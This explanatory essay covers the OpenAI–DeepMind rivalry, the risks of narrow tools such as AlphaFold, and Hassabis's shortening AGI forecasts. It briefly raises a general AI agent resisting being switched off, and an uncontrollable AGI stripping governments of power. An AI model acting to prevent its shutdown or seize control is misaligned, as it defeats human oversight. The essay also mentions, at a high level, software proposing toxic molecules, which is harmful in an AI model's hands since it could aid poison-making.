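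Emails between OpenAI's founders, released through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and by OpenAI itself, give a better explanation. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, he would like "someone other than Google to do it first". In the same email, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI".

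The email does not name DeepMind, but Google had owned it for over a year, and DeepMind's Atari paper had appeared in *Nature* that February. Fortune says DeepMind's sale to Google inspired Musk and Altman to join forces. Their later emails name DeepMind as the main opponent.

On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone "massive counteroffers tomorrow to try to kill it". He proposed raising salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. According to a later email from Greg Brockman, another founder, OpenAI had offered the founding team $175,000 each and added $100,000, or 57 per cent, the day after the launch. OpenAI raised the salaries because it feared the counteroffers, which are known only from Altman's account.

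DeepMind's progress then added to the pressure. On 22 February 2016, less than four weeks after the AlphaGo paper, Musk wrote that "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". He didn't mention AlphaGo, but he was very likely thinking of it when he wrote that DeepMind was obviously making major progress.

Musk also wanted OpenAI to have a showcase. Three days earlier he had told his colleagues that they needed something significant within six to nine months to make talented people around the world "sit up and take notice". OpenAI chose the video game Dota 2. OpenAI (2024) published the progress reports of its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. In June 2017 he described self-play as "a key path to AGI". In an email the next month, he estimated that DeepMind had rented 5,000 graphics processors from Google Brain for AlphaGo and asked to increase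 OpenAI's own number from 600 to 5,000.

OpenAI's program beat the best human players in one-on-one Dota on 11 August 2017. That night Musk wrote in an email, "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." According to OpenAI, the founders spent the next six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise far more money. OpenAI published these emails to defend itself against Musk, so its selection may not be neutral, but they show that a flagship game project led directly to talks about a larger, more commercial laboratory.

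OpenAI's founders feared DeepMind's founders. Sutskever wrote to Musk, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we," according to an index of trial exhibits compiled by Tech Emails. In December 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI had no chance of remaining relevant and that humanity's future was, unfortunately, "in the hands of Demis".

DeepMind set off the race in the sense that its aim, talent and sale to Google gave OpenAI's founders a reason to compete. Its flagship projects came too late to cause OpenAI's founding, but they probably made the race faster and more expensive. But Altman and Musk chose to compete, arguing that this would make AI safer. OpenAI also started the race to release chatbots in 2022, which Hassabis says he would have preferred to delay.

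### Whether a narrow system is safe in itself

AlphaFold cannot want anything, make plans or prevent people from switching it off, so it poses much less risk of loss of control than a general agent. Its narrowness offers much less protection against misuse by people, which is a separate risk. Aguirre makes this point himself by comparing a chainsaw, which is dangerous in the wrong hands, with a pet tiger.

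Biological and chemical tools differ in how much they could help an attacker. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of a given protein, which by itself is of little use for doing harm. Programs that design new molecules or proteins cause more concern, because the knowledge that helps a chemist avoid a toxic drug could also help someone look for a poison. In 2022 researchers at a small American drug company reported that their design software could propose thousands of molecules it predicted to be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons, though the researchers made none of them.

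An attacker would still have to make such a substance, check that it worked and find a way to spread it, all of which takes skill and equipment. Many companies that make DNA to order also screen their customers and the sequences they request. Design programs mostly help people who already have a laboratory and know how to use it. General models may widen that group, because they can explain the steps to beginners and run specialised programs for them. A narrow tool therefore becomes more dangerous when general agents can run it, even if nobody changes the tool.

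DeepMind took some precautions. It left viral proteins out of the AlphaFold database, and it said in May 2024 that it had consulted more than 50 experts in biosecurity, research and industry about the risks of AlphaFold 3 and its predecessors. The limits on the AlphaFold 3 website may have reduced misuse too, whatever their commercial purpose.

Other groups built comparable programs within months and gave them away, so DeepMind's precautions applied only to its own program. This is a problem for the tool AI position. Aguirre wants strong restrictions on releasing tools that could help people make weapons, while biologists admire AlphaFold 2 largely because anyone can use it. For structure prediction, the benefits of free release seem much larger than the risks, but the same policy could be reckless for a program that designs viruses.

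### Hassabis's shortening forecasts

If AGI were decades away, Hassabis could have both his scientific stage and a long period of preparation, but by his own forecasts there is less and less time for either.

| Date of forecast | When he expected AGI | Implied years |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 50 per cent chance within 5 to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within 5 years | By 2031 |
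| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 or 2030 |
| June 2026 | 3 to 5 years | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

The 2025 forecast comes from Wilkins's *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (2025), and the May forecast comes from Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). The other three come from The Paper's *From "Three to Five Years" to "Two to Three Years"* (2026), which takes the latest from a Wall Street Journal interview. In that interview, Hassabis said that AGI would come soon and that he kept moving his timetable closer.

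These remarks come from interviews, and only the first includes a probability, so small differences between them may mean nothing. But the overall change is large. In 16 months, the early end of his range moved 20 months earlier and the late end moved more than five and a half years earlier, so he has mostly stopped allowing for a slow arrival.

The October forecast also reverses the order he had wanted. He told The Guardian he would have liked AlphaFold-style projects, and perhaps a cure for cancer, to come before general AI left the laboratory. On his timetable, AGI will arrive before the trial results for Isomorphic's first drug, even if the drug moves through trials as fast as Insilico's did.

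### Why he stays in the race, and the best reply

In June 2026, Hassabis told an audience at Stanford that AGI was arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, and that he feared a race to the bottom among the leading laboratories (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). In July he published an essay calling for urgent action on the risks, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*.

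He says he is carrying on mainly because AGI could bring enormous benefits, above all in medicine, and because he wants to influence how it arrives. According to InternetUA's *"It's Soon"* (2026), he told The Wall Street Journal that winning means helping humanity to bring AGI into the world safely and for everyone's benefit. In his August memo, he wrote about winning in a more conventional sense, saying that Google had "all the ingredients to lead from here, and I firmly believe we will".

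A rumour from the same week complicates this. Synced's *Latest Leak* (2026) relays a report by the site Pathfounders that Hassabis had planned to leave Google with Jeff Dean, and that managers persuaded him to stay because they feared for the share price. The report relies on unnamed industry sources. Even if it is true, Hassabis could have continued AGI research outside Google.

The argument for Hassabis staying in the AGI race is that other companies would continue without him and might take less care. But Sam Altman used nearly the same argument in 2015 to justify creating a competitor to Google. Any lab can believe it is more careful than the others, and each one that joins the race leaves the rest less time to work carefully.

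A careful laboratory makes AGI safer by competing only if it reduces the risk of disaster by more than it adds by speeding up the race. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that this risk is 10 per cent if a careless laboratory builds AGI first and 6 per cent if a careful one does. A careful laboratory with a one-in-four chance of being first lowers the overall risk by 1 percentage point. But its presence also makes every laboratory hurry, which raises the risk whoever wins. Competing makes the world safer if the extra hurry adds half a point, but less safe if it adds 2 points. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a laboratory's estimates usually come from its own employees.

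Tegmark would reject the choice between racing and giving up. In Lisbon he called AGI development "a suicide race" and argued that no government, including China's, has a reason to build something that would take away its power. He wants the United States and China each to set binding safety standards at home and then press other countries to do the same. This proposal is the best reply to Hassabis because it doesn't require Google to stop alone. Its weakness is that it assumes both governments will believe AGI is uncontrollable before either decides it can control it.

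Hassabis accepts part of this. He told Axios in May that safety work "needs to be accelerated" and that he was discussing possible measures with the heads of other leading labs, though he would not give details. By October, according to The Paper, he was warning that laws made before people understand the technology would almost certainly be wrong, and that bad regulation is worse than none. That warning would be more convincing from someone who expected AGI in 20 years, because on a timetable of two to three years, waiting for that understanding could mean passing the laws after AGI has arrived.
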